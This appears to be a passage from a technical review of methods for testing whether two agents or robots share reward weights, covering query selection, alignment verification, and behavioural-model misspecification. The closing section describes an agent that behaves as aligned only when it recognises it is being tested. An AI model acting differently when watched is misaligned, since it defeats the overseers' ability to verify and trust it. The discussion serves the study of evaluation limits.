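(These numbers are smaller than the earlier ones because they measure how much of the tester's uncertainty goes away. With two equally likely candidates there are only 0.69 nats of it to begin with.)

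Information gain also favours questions that are easy to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. If it used volume removal, it might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. That question splits the range in half, but nobody could answer it.

In simulations of four robot tasks with 100 random sets of weights, the robot learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal, and its questions led to fewer wrong answers. The researchers then asked 15 people about two simulated tasks and 12 about a real robot arm, with 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. *Learning Reward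 Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also found that learning was faster with information gain, in simulations and with real users.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. If questions carry a penalty, the tester subtracts it from each question's information gain and stops once no remaining question is worth asking. As they acknowledge, the method relies on a model of how the agent makes mistakes. If that model is wrong, the method may pick questions that are much less informative than it calculates.

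Active learning tailors its questions to a single agent, as Brown and colleagues note, so A and B would soon be answering different questions. If either agent's ratio varies with the situation, some of the difference between their estimates will come from the questions. A tester can avoid this by giving both agents every question that the method picks for either of them. It is better still to choose questions for what they reveal about the difference between the agents. A question about how much A minds noise may reveal a lot about A's weights, but it won't help compare the agents if the tester already knows that both mind noise equally.

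A tester who checks for a significant difference after every answer, and stops on finding one, will get far more false alarms than the nominal 5%. The tester should either fix the number of questions beforehand or use a test designed for repeated checks.

### Testing where two models disagree

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) compared two models of the same person, each with its own set of weights. To find out which model was better, they chose questions to ask people on which the two models disagreed.

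A study of moral dilemmas had 450 participants, and a study of films had 449. Each person made 20 choices between two options, such as two films to watch. A computer then fitted two models to the answers. For some participants, one model used ten dimensions that a language model had found and named, such as "privacy" for the dilemmas or "humor intensity" for the films, while the other used ten random combinations of the same text features. For the rest, both models used the named dimensions, but only one also used their feedback. After each choice, these participants saw what the model had inferred about them (for example, that they love action films) and could either reject it or move it to another point on a five-point scale.

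At the end, each participant rated the accuracy of one prediction from each model. The software chose the two pairs of options for these predictions by giving priority first to pairs the participant hadn't seen, then to pairs on which the models predicted opposite choices, and then to pairs on which one model's prediction was confident. The models' predictions usually differed on the chosen pairs, but this procedure didn't guarantee it.

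The table shows how much better the more elaborate model did. Accuracy is the percentage of the 20 choices that a model predicted correctly when it was fitted to the other 19 each time.

| Comparison | Dilemmas: accuracy | Dilemmas: rating | Films: accuracy | Films: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +1.46 | +6.8 | +2.17 |
| Adding feedback by rejecting inferences | +4.5 | +0.43 | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.70 |
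| Adding feedback on the five-point scale | +2.3 | +0.81 | +2.6 | +0.52 |

The named dimensions clearly helped, but the effect of the feedback is harder to judge because the researchers calculated these accuracies after tuning the models, while participants had rated predictions from untuned ones. With the original settings, feedback improved accuracy on films by only 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points, neither significant, yet people still gave the predictions higher ratings. They may have liked a model more because they had helped to correct it, or found its predictions convincing once they saw them. A better test would be to have people choose without seeing any prediction, then check which model was right.

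Choosing pairs because two models disagree about them also makes the models look more different than they usually are. A and B disagree about 15% of shortcuts that save between 0 and 20 minutes, but they would disagree about every shortcut in a test limited to those saving between 4 and 7 minutes. Such a test is good for finding out whether two agents differ, but the tester needs an ordinary sample of situations to find out how often.

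### Control probes

A tester should include some probes on which the rival weights agree, to check that the agent is answering the question at all.

One kind of scenario offers a *dominated option*, which is worse in every respect. Suppose a detour takes 5 minutes longer than the main road and also does one unit of damage. At β = 1, A would choose it about once in 8,000 offers, and B even less often. If an agent chooses it several times in a short test, it has probably misread the options or is answering some questions at random, or the tester is wrong about which features it considers good. The dominated option has to be clearly worse, since a noisy agent will often choose one that is only slightly worse. Each of these scenarios uses up a trial and reveals almost nothing about the trade-off ratio. An agent that answers a fifth of all questions at random will choose the dominated option a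 tenth of the time, so the chance of seeing it do so at least once is 65% in ten trials and 96% in thirty.

A tester can also repeat a question with the options in the opposite order. A single change of answer means little, because noise alone makes A answer two identical five-minute offers differently 39% of the time. The tester should compare rates over many offers. With the bias towards the first option described earlier, A would take the five-minute shortcut 88% of the time when it was listed first and 50% when it was listed second. This check works poorly with lopsided offers, such as a ten-minute shortcut, because the same bias would hardly affect how often A takes them.

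The third check is to reword the question without changing the facts. "One parcel in ten arrives dented" and "nine parcels in ten arrive undamaged" describe the same outcome, and so do "saves five minutes" and "avoids a five-minute delay". If an agent's ratio is 4 with one wording and 6 with the other, the tester hasn't found a single ratio that describes the agent. A difference between 4 for that agent and 5 for another would then mean little, because rewording the question moves the first agent's ratio by twice as much.

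## Certifying agreement with a short test

A tester who only wants to know whether a robot is good enough doesn't have to measure its weights. Brown and colleagues compare this problem to a driving test. The tester knows what good behaviour is, the robot has already learned its own reward function, and a few questions should be enough to decide whether it passes. The tester uses the same test for every robot, whereas active learning tailors its questions to one agent.

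### What a robot has to do to pass

Brown and colleagues call a policy π′ *ε-aligned* with the tester's reward function R in a given environment if, for every state s,

V*(s) − V′(s) ≤ ε

Here V*(s) is the best score anyone could get from s, and V′(s) is the score that π′ gets. Both scores use R, so the left-hand side is the tester's regret. If ε = 0, the robot is exactly aligned. The best test is the shortest one that keeps two error rates below chosen limits: how often a misaligned robot passes, and how often an aligned one fails.

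Under this definition, A can be aligned with B even if B isn't aligned with A. Suppose A and B each face a single shortcut that saves six minutes and does one unit of damage. A values it at +2 and takes it, while B values it at −1 and refuses. With ε = 1.5, A is aligned with B, because B loses only 1 point if A decides. But B isn't aligned with A, because A loses 2 points if B decides. The result also depends on the scale of the tester's weights. If C has the same trade-off ratio as A but weights twice as large, C would lose 4 points from B's refusal.

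The definition doesn't include the robot's own weights, so a robot whose weights are very different from the tester's can still be aligned.

### Building the test

Suppose A is testing the robot in the earlier example of a depot and a yard. Assume the robot makes no mistakes and its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as A's. A first works out its own best policy, which is to take the lane from the depot and the rough track from the yard. Then, for each state, A subtracts the feature totals of each worse action from those of its best action, assuming it follows its best policy afterwards.

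| State | Comparison | Difference (minutes, damage) | Score with A's weights | Score with B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Lane, not main road | (6, 0.9) | +2.4 | −0.3 |
| Yard | Rough track, not paved track | (8, 1) | +4 | +1 |

These differences form the rows of a matrix Δ. A robot with weights w′ passes if every entry of Δw′ is above zero. The weights that pass form the *aligned reward polytope*, a region with flat sides. B fails at the depot.

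Before using the matrix, the tester removes any row that the others imply. For each row, a linear program checks whether weights that satisfy the remaining rows could violate it. If A is sure that saving time is good and damage is bad, the depot row is enough, since a ratio below 6.67 is also below 8. Without that assumption, A also needs the yard row to exclude robots such as one with weights (−2, 15), which treats saving time as bad and damage as good.

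The consistent reward set would be too lenient a test, because it requires only that A's policy be *one* of the robot's best policies. A robot with a ratio of exactly 6.67 belongs to A's consistent set, but it is indifferent at the depot and might take the main road, which would lose A 2.4 points. A robot that cares about nothing also belongs to the set, but the strict inequality excludes both robots.

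If every row is positive, the robot can't improve on A's policy by changing a single action, so that policy is optimal for the robot too. Every other action is strictly worse, so the robot has no other optimal policy and will do exactly what A would do.

This argument can fail if the tester is indifferent between two actions. Suppose the main road now saves 1 minute. The lane neither adds nor saves time, and it leads to a yard with two tracks. One track saves nothing, and the other saves 4 minutes but does one unit of damage. A is indifferent between the tracks, so Δ has no row for the yard. If A's policy uses the first track, the only row is (1, 0), for taking the main road at the depot. A robot with weights (1, −1) passes, but it would take the lane and then the damaging track, which A scores one point lower than the main road. Brown and colleagues overlook this case in their proof because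 they treat A's policy as optimal for every robot that passes. The tester can fix this by adding rows for every way of breaking its own ties.

### What the tester can ask

The matrix tests an agent's weights, which the tester may have to work out from other answers. Brown and colleagues consider four kinds of question. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

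| The robot reports | Questions needed | How the tester uses the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 | Checks Δw′ > 0 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k | Solves for the weights, then checks Δw′ > 0 |
| The long-run values of states and actions | At most k(d + 1) | Works out the rewards, then the weights |
| Which of two routes it prefers | Depends on the environment | Checks that each answer matches the tester's |

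If a robot reports a reward of 6 for the rough track and 2 for the paved one, the paved track's reward gives a weight of 1 on a minute, and the rough track's reward then gives a weight of −4 on damage. If the robot instead reports a value of 2.4 for taking the lane and 6 for being in the yard, the reward for the lane itself is 2.4 − 0.9 × 6 = −3.

A robot that can report its weights accurately hardly needs a behavioural test, and Brown and colleagues describe that case as mainly of theoretical interest. Asking which of two routes the robot prefers is more useful, because the tester never has to see the weights. In the depot example, two of these questions reproduce the two rows exactly. When actions have chance outcomes, one pair of routes may not match a row, and the tester may need more questions.

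### An island with water

In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot on an island gets 50 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 for each square of land and loses 50 for each square of water. Their method produced a test with only two questions, which check that the robot prefers reaching the goal to visiting more land, and land to water, as it should.

To see which weights such a test lets through, take a smaller island with the same rewards.

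```
start    water    goal
land     land     land
```

The start is also on land. The robot moves up, down, left or right, stays put if it hits the edge, and stops when it reaches the goal. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The tester's best route goes round the water.

Each of the five squares other than the goal has one best move and three worse ones, which gives 15 rows. All but two are redundant. With features in the order (goal, land, water), these are:

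- (0.1, −1, 0), for finishing now instead of staying on land for another step
- (−0.171, 2.71, −1), for walking round the water instead of wading through it

| Robot | Weights (goal, land, water) | Land squares as bad as one water square | First row | Second row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | (50, −1, −50) | 50 | 6 | 38.7 | |
| H | (50, −1, −12) | 12 | 6 | 0.7 | Passes |
| J | (50, −10, −50) | 5 | 15 | 14.4 | Passes |
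| K | (50, −1, −10) | 10 | 6 | −1.3 | Fails |

H and J pass although their trade-off ratios are far from the tester's. J's ratio is even further from the tester's than K's, yet K fails. A robot with weights (50, 4, −1), which gives walking on land a positive weight, would also pass.

These results are correct by the definition of alignment. H and J walk round the water as the tester would, while K wades through it and loses the tester 34.9 points. But the tester learns very little about a robot's weights from a pass, and the certificate is valid only on this island. If the way round were one square longer, H would wade through the water and the tester would lose 30.9 points.

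### Testing for more than one environment

If the tester knows in advance which environments matter, it can collect the rows from all of them into one matrix. A robot that passes the resulting test is aligned in every one of those environments. H would fail a test that included the island with the longer way round.

Choosing the environments well makes a large difference. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study the reverse problem of teaching a reward function to a robot. They prove that if a second environment allows feature differences that no combination of routes in the first can produce, even unlimited feedback from the first cannot rule out some wrong weights. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new inequalities until it has them all, then picks questions the same way.

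In one experiment, they generated 50 grids with the same reward function and kept ten for evaluation. Robots taught by their algorithm had no regret on those ten grids, while those taught with the same number of randomly chosen questions had substantial regret. A tester could choose test environments the same way, but this would give no guarantee for environments unlike those the tester chose from.

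Brown and colleagues prove a much broader result, that two test environments are enough to certify a robot for every environment with the same states and rewards, whatever the actions do. The tester must be able to build any environment, but the reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of known features.

The tester first rescales its rewards to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled reward = (R − min) / (max − min)

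In both environments, the robot can stay in its current state for good or take a gamble, as in Amin and Singh's method. The gamble leads permanently to the tester's best state with probability α, and otherwise to its worst. In the first environment, α is below the tester's rescaled reward for the current state by ε(1 − γ)/2, so the robot should stay. In the second, α is above it by the same amount, so the robot should gamble. (The tester never sets α below 0 or above 1.)

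For example, suppose a state has a rescaled reward of 0.6, with ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.5. The margin is 0.2 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.05, so the robot must refuse a 0.55 chance of the best state and accept a 0.65 chance. If it does both, its own rescaled reward for the state is between 0.55 and 0.65.

When this holds for every state, the tester and the robot differ by at most 0.05 per step. With γ = 0.5, those differences add up to at most 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1 over a whole task. The robot may undervalue the tester's best policy by up to 0.1 and overvalue its own best policy by up to 0.1. The tester's regret is at most the sum of these errors, 0.2, in any environment.

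This test restricts the robot's trade-offs much more than the island test does. Suppose the states are three permanent outcomes for a delivery: ten minutes saved with no damage, no time saved with one unit of damage, and ten minutes saved with one unit of damage. A gives them 10, −4 and 6 points, so the third has a rescaled reward of 10/14, or 0.71. For B it is 10/17, or 0.59. With a margin of 0.05, B fails because it accepts a gamble that it should refuse. A robot that likes saving time, and whose reward is a weighted sum of the two features, passes only if the ratio of its weights is between about 3.1 and 5.1.

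Each of the two queries returns the robot's whole policy, so the robot has to reveal far more than two answers. With 100 states, the tester gets 98 answers from each environment. Amin and Singh's method needed about 20 environments for 100 states, but it measured an unknown reward function rather than checking whether it matched a known one.

The margin also depends on the discount factor, which Brown and colleagues allow to vary between environments. A robot that passes with a margin of 0.05 might lose the tester up to 1 point, rather than 0.2, in an environment with γ = 0.9. The tester should therefore calculate the margin from the highest discount factor that the robot will face.

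The proof also has to exclude a robot that is indifferent to everything, since rescaling its rewards would mean dividing by zero. Such a robot could pass the test by chance, choosing "stay" in the first environment and "gamble" in the second, and then do anything afterwards.

Passing is sufficient for alignment but not necessary. Suppose there are three states, with rescaled rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 for the tester and 1, 0.7 and 0 for the robot. The robot refuses the 0.65 chance and fails, but it overvalues only one state, by 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the steps after the first have a total weight of 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, so the tester never loses more than 0.1 through this mistake. The robot is therefore within the limit of 0.2 in every environment with that discount factor.

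### When the robot only acts

Many robots can't report rewards or compare routes. The tester can only put them in a state and see what they do. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the states:

- *Critical states* are those where the tester's best action beats the average action by more than a set threshold.
- *Set cover optimal teaching* (SCOT) finds a small set of routes that would teach the tester's reward function to a learner, and asks what the robot would do at each step along them.
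- The *black-box polytope* method asks about the states behind the rows that survive in Δ.

In every case, the robot passes if all its actions are optimal for the tester. An aligned robot never fails, but a misaligned one may pass. One reason is that each row assumes the robot will follow the tester's policy afterwards, but its choice depends on its own plans. A misaligned robot can also pass by luck. On the small island, the black-box polytope method tests the robot on two squares, so a robot that moves at random passes one time in 16.

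To compare the methods, Brown and colleagues generated random grids of different sizes with different numbers of features, and gave each test to misaligned robots. Tests of the robots' weights or their preferences between routes caught all the misaligned robots, and SCOT caught nearly all. The black-box polytope method used fewer questions than SCOT but passed more misaligned robots. The critical-states method used the most questions, and its tests grew with the size of the grid even when the number of features stayed the same, because many of the questions repeated each other. Its accuracy also depended heavily on the threshold.

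Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester knows nothing about how a robot chooses, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a robot that acts at random could give the right answer every time by chance. A robot that takes the right action 99% of the time would pass 100 questions about the same state 37% of the time, and the tester would need 299 questions to have a 95% chance of catching it.

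This rules out certainty about *exact* alignment, a very strict standard. A robot that makes a mistake once in a hundred actions may still be ε-aligned if the mistake loses little value. A tester who could see the robot's action probabilities could also verify exact alignment in a finite environment by checking that every action with positive probability is optimal.

If the tester assumes that the robot is rational, it can draw conclusions about states it never asked about, which avoids the impossibility result. Part of that assumption is that the robot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a language model can recognise a test, its good behaviour in a finite set of tests doesn't show that it would behave well elsewhere.

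### When the tester can't write down its values

So far the tester has known its own reward function, but most people don't know theirs. Brown and colleagues therefore also built tests from a person's preferences, using the driving simulator from Sadigh and colleagues' work on active queries.

The computer first asks the person to choose between pairs of trajectories, picking questions by information gain. The answers give a set of inequalities on the person's weights and a posterior over them. The computer removes repeated questions, and those where the two trajectories differ in value by less than ε under the posterior mean, since a nearly aligned robot might get these wrong. It then removes questions whose inequalities already follow from the others. A robot passes if it agrees with the person on all that remain.

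The best tests were 100% accurate with simulated people, whose true weights the researchers knew. One of these tests needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated person had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the short test only predicted the result of a much longer test of the same kind. The researchers counted a robot as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on every sufficiently clear-cut question from a pool of at least 1,000. They didn't measure how much regret the robots would cause on the road.

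In a pilot study with real human preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, the test's accuracy peaked at 72%. They had aimed for a roughly even mix of aligned and misaligned robots, so guessing would have been right about half the time. At low values of ε, the test failed too many aligned robots because it kept questions with noisy answers. At high values, it had too few questions left and passed too many misaligned robots. The labels were also rough, because the researchers looked at one optimal trajectory for each reward function and called the function aligned if the driving looked reasonable. They admit that this was unjustified, since a car might drive well on that route but badly in situations it rarely reaches.

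*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) deals more directly with unknown human values. A robot learns from demonstrations and has to decide when it has seen enough. It draws many possible reward functions from its posterior and calculates its policy's regret under each. It stops asking for demonstrations once it is confident that, say, 95% of the posterior has regret below a limit. In a small grid with four features, five or six demonstrations brought the upper bound on regret close to zero.

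Trinh and colleagues divide regret by the gap between the best policy and a random one, so that the scale of the weights doesn't affect the result. In the earlier example of shortcuts that save between 0 and 20 minutes, A gains 6.4 minutes per decision by choosing for itself and would gain 3 by choosing at random, a gap of 3.4 minutes. A loses 0.225 minutes by letting B choose, which is 6.6% of the gap, and C would get the same percentage.

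### Scoring agreement by degree

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) object that verification gives only a pass or a fail, and that Brown and colleagues define alignment by optimal policies alone. Two reward functions can lead to the same best policy but rank other policies differently. This matters while a robot is still learning, when it often behaves badly.

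Their alternative, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, compares how a person and a reward function rank the same pairs of trajectories. If neither ranks any pair as a tie, the coefficient is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / (all pairs)

A score of 1 means they agree on every pair, and −1 means they agree on none. The full formula also adjusts for ties. The person only has to supply preferences, not a reward function. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, seeing the coefficient helped them choose reward functions that led to good policies, and 82% preferred having it.

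The coefficient can also compare two agents. If A and B each compare the main road with shortcuts that do one unit of damage and save 2, 3, 5, 8 or 10 minutes, they disagree only about the five-minute shortcut, so their score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

Including pairs of bad options makes the comparison of weights more sensitive. Brown and colleagues' driving tests already included some, because the computer often asked the person to compare two poor trajectories. When the researchers tried much longer tests of randomly generated questions, these comparisons made the tests so strict that almost no reward function passed. Such strictness is a flaw in a test of good driving, because a robot that always takes the best route never has to choose between two bad ones. But a tester checking whether two agents have the same trade-off ratios should ask those questions. On the small island, for example,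 the tester would rather cross ten squares of land than one of water, while J would rather cross the water, even though both take the same route to the goal.

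## When different choices do not mean different values

On the small island, J takes the tester's route although its weights are very different. Two agents with the same weights can also act differently, because they believe different things, plan differently or have different options. A tester who assumes the wrong behavioural model may report a difference in values that doesn't exist, or miss one that does.

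### Mistaken beliefs

Suppose robot L has A's weights, (1, −4), but believes that every shortcut does 1.75 times as much damage as it really does. For each unit of real damage, L takes 1.75 × 4 = 7 points off the score, so it makes the same choices as B. If the two also have the same β, they make mistakes equally often. Robot M has B's weights but expects only 0.57 units of damage for every real one, so it acts like A.

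| Robot | Weights | Damage it expects from one real unit | Apparent ratio | Ratio once it knows the true damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −4) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | (1, −7) | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| L | (1, −4) | 1.75 | 7 | 4 |
| M | (1, −7) | 0.57 | 4 | 7 |

A tester who assumes that all four robots know the true damage will wrongly conclude that A and L have different values and that A and M have the same values. Ordinary shortcuts can't correct these errors, because the tester can infer from the choices only the product of the weight a robot puts on damage and the damage it expects.

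The simplest remedy is to tell the robots how much damage a shortcut does. If they believe that a five-minute shortcut does exactly one unit of damage, A and L will take it, while B and M will refuse. The tester can also ask each robot to predict the damage. L would predict 1.75 units, and dividing its apparent ratio of 7 by 1.75 gives its actual ratio, 4.

Doing both is safer. If L only half believes the tester, it will expect 1.375 units and its apparent ratio will be 5.5, which matches neither A's nor B's. Telling L the true damage and then asking for its estimate again would explain the discrepancy.

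Varying the amount of damage exposes some mistaken beliefs but not others. Suppose a robot with A's weights adds 0.75 units to every estimate instead of multiplying it. Its apparent ratio is 7 when a shortcut does one unit of damage but 4.3 when it does ten. The ratios for B and L are both 7 in either case, so this test can't tell L from B.

A would lose exactly as much by letting L make its decisions as by letting B make them. However, the tester can fix L's behaviour by correcting its beliefs, but can't fix B's that way.

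Different beliefs can even lead agents with opposite values to make the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and can lose only if her opponent Bob has four tens. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he does. Armstrong and Mindermann say we could probably tell which by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand. This is the same test as telling a robot the true damage.

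### Planning and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann use Alice to illustrate a more general problem. They call whatever turns an agent's reward function into a policy its *planner*, which includes the agent's biases and its skill at getting what it wants. Even if a tester knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, that policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and still produce the same policy.

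Here are four explanations of A's behaviour, which all make identical predictions.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest score | 1 point per minute saved, −4 per unit of damage |
| Picks the option with the lowest score | −1 point per minute saved, 4 per unit of damage |
| Follows A's policy whatever the reward | Always zero |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for doing what A does, 0 for anything else |

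This is worse than the ambiguity that remains when the tester has the right behavioural model. New environments may not resolve it, because all four explanations already cover every environment.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function, and argue that this doesn't help:

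1. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only a little more code to apply one to the other and get the policy.
2. Once a program has the policy, a little more code gives a planner that always follows it, along with a reward of zero.
3. This empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code. A robot that loves damage and always picks what it likes least is therefore about as simple as one that hates damage and picks what it likes most.

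Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include how much stronger. *preferences and biases the information argument* makes the same point more briefly. A person's preferences and biases contain more information than their policy, so the extra information has to come from somewhere other than the policy.

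This last step is weaker than the others. Human behaviour is complicated, so the shortest explanation that produces it might still be long. The reasonable explanation contains more information than the policy, but every explanation does, so this does not support the step. Armstrong and Mindermann call the step a conjecture and say that their arguments for it are mostly qualitative.

The argument about reversal doesn't depend on that conjecture. Code that picks the lowest score is as short as code that picks the highest, so simplicity gives a tester almost no reason to think that A dislikes damage.

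*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that we can deduce people's preferences from their behaviour and a full account of their irrationality, which amounts to knowing their planner. That is too optimistic for a single environment, since E and F have the same planner and different values but behave identically at the depot and the yard.

### Whether modest assumptions are enough

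People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, called *normative assumptions*, that they didn't learn from observation alone. These assumptions might not have to be elaborate. *preferences and biases the information argument* suggests that, for an AI that understands human concepts, it could be enough to tell it that a given collection of psychology research is roughly true.

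Two assumptions rule out the three strange explanations of A's behaviour. If A cares about minutes or damage and nothing else, its reward can't be zero, and it can't be a reward for doing whatever A does. If A usually picks what it values more, it can't be an agent that likes damage but always picks the option it values least.

From these assumptions, the tester can work out which features A likes, but not its exact ratio. Suppose a robot takes a shortcut only if it saves more than 7 minutes per unit of damage. Each available shortcut does one unit of damage and saves between 0 and 20 minutes, with every value equally likely. If the tester assumes that the robot achieves at least 95% of the gain possible by its own standards, its true ratio could be anything from 3.3 to 9.4 minutes per unit of damage. L achieves 96.5%, so the tester can't distinguish L from B by assuming that an agent is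 close to optimal.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn from data how an agent plans. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A tester who instead assumes the student is biased towards immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

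Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption isn't enough by itself, because an agent could consistently pick what it likes least. They therefore also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the tester already knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks.

The researchers tested these assumptions on simulated agents that moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned how each agent planned, and the researchers then used it to infer the agent's rewards. This approach could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, which reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. The result is therefore better evidence about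 the neural network than about whether the assumptions were strong enough.

Knowing what an agent wants in some tasks would solve the problem with L. Suppose L is known to value a unit of damage at 5 minutes in one job, but takes only shortcuts that save more than 8.75 minutes per unit. This shows that L overestimates damage by 75%, so the tester can divide L's apparent ratio of 7 in its usual job by 1.75 to get 4. This works only if L makes the same mistake in both jobs. Shah and colleagues call their assumption of consistent planning a strong one, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

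### Which errors the standard models tolerate

No behavioural model is exactly right, so a tester needs to know which errors do harm. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied what happens when a tester assumes one link between reward and policy but the agent follows another. They counted an inferred reward function as good enough if it had the same optimal policies as the true one. They also considered a stricter requirement, that the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

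They found that the assumption of perfect optimality is very sensitive to error. For example, if delivery robot A refuses a ten-minute shortcut by mistake, a tester who assumes that A never makes mistakes will conclude that its ratio is at least 10. The noisy model behind the logit formula is robust to at least moderate errors, and maximum causal entropy falls in between.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead. Skalse and Abate found the discounting result somewhat surprising because researchers often choose the factor fairly arbitrarily.

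To see how a wrong discount factor distorts a comparison, suppose two robots have weights of (1, −4), but one doesn't discount and the other has a discount factor γ of 0.9. The shortcut saves time immediately, but the damage may come several steps later. The table shows how many saved minutes offset one unit of damage for each robot.

| Steps before the damage | No discounting | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
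| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.4 |

Suppose two robots care equally about damage, but the second gives less weight to later outcomes. If taking a shortcut always causes damage five steps later, a tester who assumes that neither robot discounts the future will conclude that the second cares much less about damage. Offering shortcuts with different delays before the damage would show that the robots differ only in patience.

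With people, there may be no correct discount factor to find. Shah and colleagues give the example of choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically choose the $110, but when the 30 days are up, some would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow. With any fixed discount factor, the preference would be the same on both dates.

At that stage, Skalse and Abate assumed unlimited data and asked only whether the inferred reward met the standard, not how much harm an error does. A small error may be harmless in practice. If the second robot's damage always comes five steps later and the tester assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9, the estimated ratio is 4.2 instead of 4, which is within a 20% equivalence margin.

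### Human biases and missing options

Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested reward inference on simulated people with a range of biases from psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

They also found that biases can be useful if the tester knows about them. In one of their examples, an agent near a hole can move away or take a chance on one of two rewards. A rational agent moves away whichever reward is larger, so its choice doesn't show which one it prefers. An optimistic agent goes for the larger reward, so its choice does show this. But a tester who thought the optimistic agent was rational might conclude that it valued the reward enough to justify the risk.

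A tester can also be wrong about what the agent could have chosen. Suppose A knows a third route that saves 7 minutes and does no damage. That route scores 7 and the ten-minute shortcut scores 6, so A refuses the shortcut. A tester who doesn't know about the third route will think A preferred the main road, and conclude that A's ratio is at least 10.

Missing options can hide a difference too. If a fallen tree blocks every shortcut, A and B will both use the main road, and a tester who hasn't noticed the tree will think they agree. In 2020, Rachel Freedman and colleagues studied what happens when an agent's options are wrongly assumed. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman's team found cases where the consequences for reward inference were catastrophic. Before comparing two agents' choices, the tester should check which options each agent had and knew about.

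### When a shared bias cancels

A tester comparing two agents doesn't always need to know how they plan. If both have exactly the same planner, including the same beliefs, and they act differently in the same situation, their reward functions must be different. This is true whatever the planner is, because one planner can't turn one reward function into two policies. (The difference may only be one of scale, as it is for A and C when their choices are noisy.)

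The converse isn't true, as E and F show. The assumption that two agents share a planner also needs support. It is reasonable for two copies of a program that differ only in their weights, but not for A and L.

It is harder to measure how far apart the agents are, because the answer depends on the form of the bias. The table shows what a tester would infer about A and B if both had the same bias and the tester ignored it. Each shortcut does one unit of damage.

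| Bias shared by both robots | A's apparent ratio | B's apparent ratio | B's divided by A's | B's minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Overestimating damage by 75% | 7 | 12.25 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| Treating any shortcut as 2 minutes longer than it is | 6 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Believing that shortcuts do no damage | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

If both robots multiply the damage by the same number, the error cancels when the tester divides one ratio by the other. If both add the same number of minutes to the shortcut, the error cancels only when the tester subtracts one ratio from the other. If both ignore damage, the difference between them disappears.

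A shared bias can make two agents pass an equivalence test that they should fail. Suppose two robots have ratios of 4 and 5, a difference of 25%. If both treat every shortcut as 2 minutes longer than it is, their apparent ratios are 6 and 7, which differ by only 17% and so fall within a 20% margin.

A bias that would cancel when two agents answer the same questions may not cancel when they answer different ones, as they would with active learning. For example, two robots might both have A's weights and add 0.75 units to every estimate of damage. If one gets only shortcuts that do one unit of damage and the other only shortcuts that do ten, their apparent ratios will be 7 and 4.3, although the robots are identical.

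### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose B acts as if its ratio were 4 whenever a tester's camera is running, and as if it were 7 otherwise. B would appear to agree with A in every filmed test, however well the tester chose the shortcuts.

Santos-Grueiro proves that behaviour alone can't rule this out under three assumptions:

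- The tester observes the agent in only a finite set of interactions.
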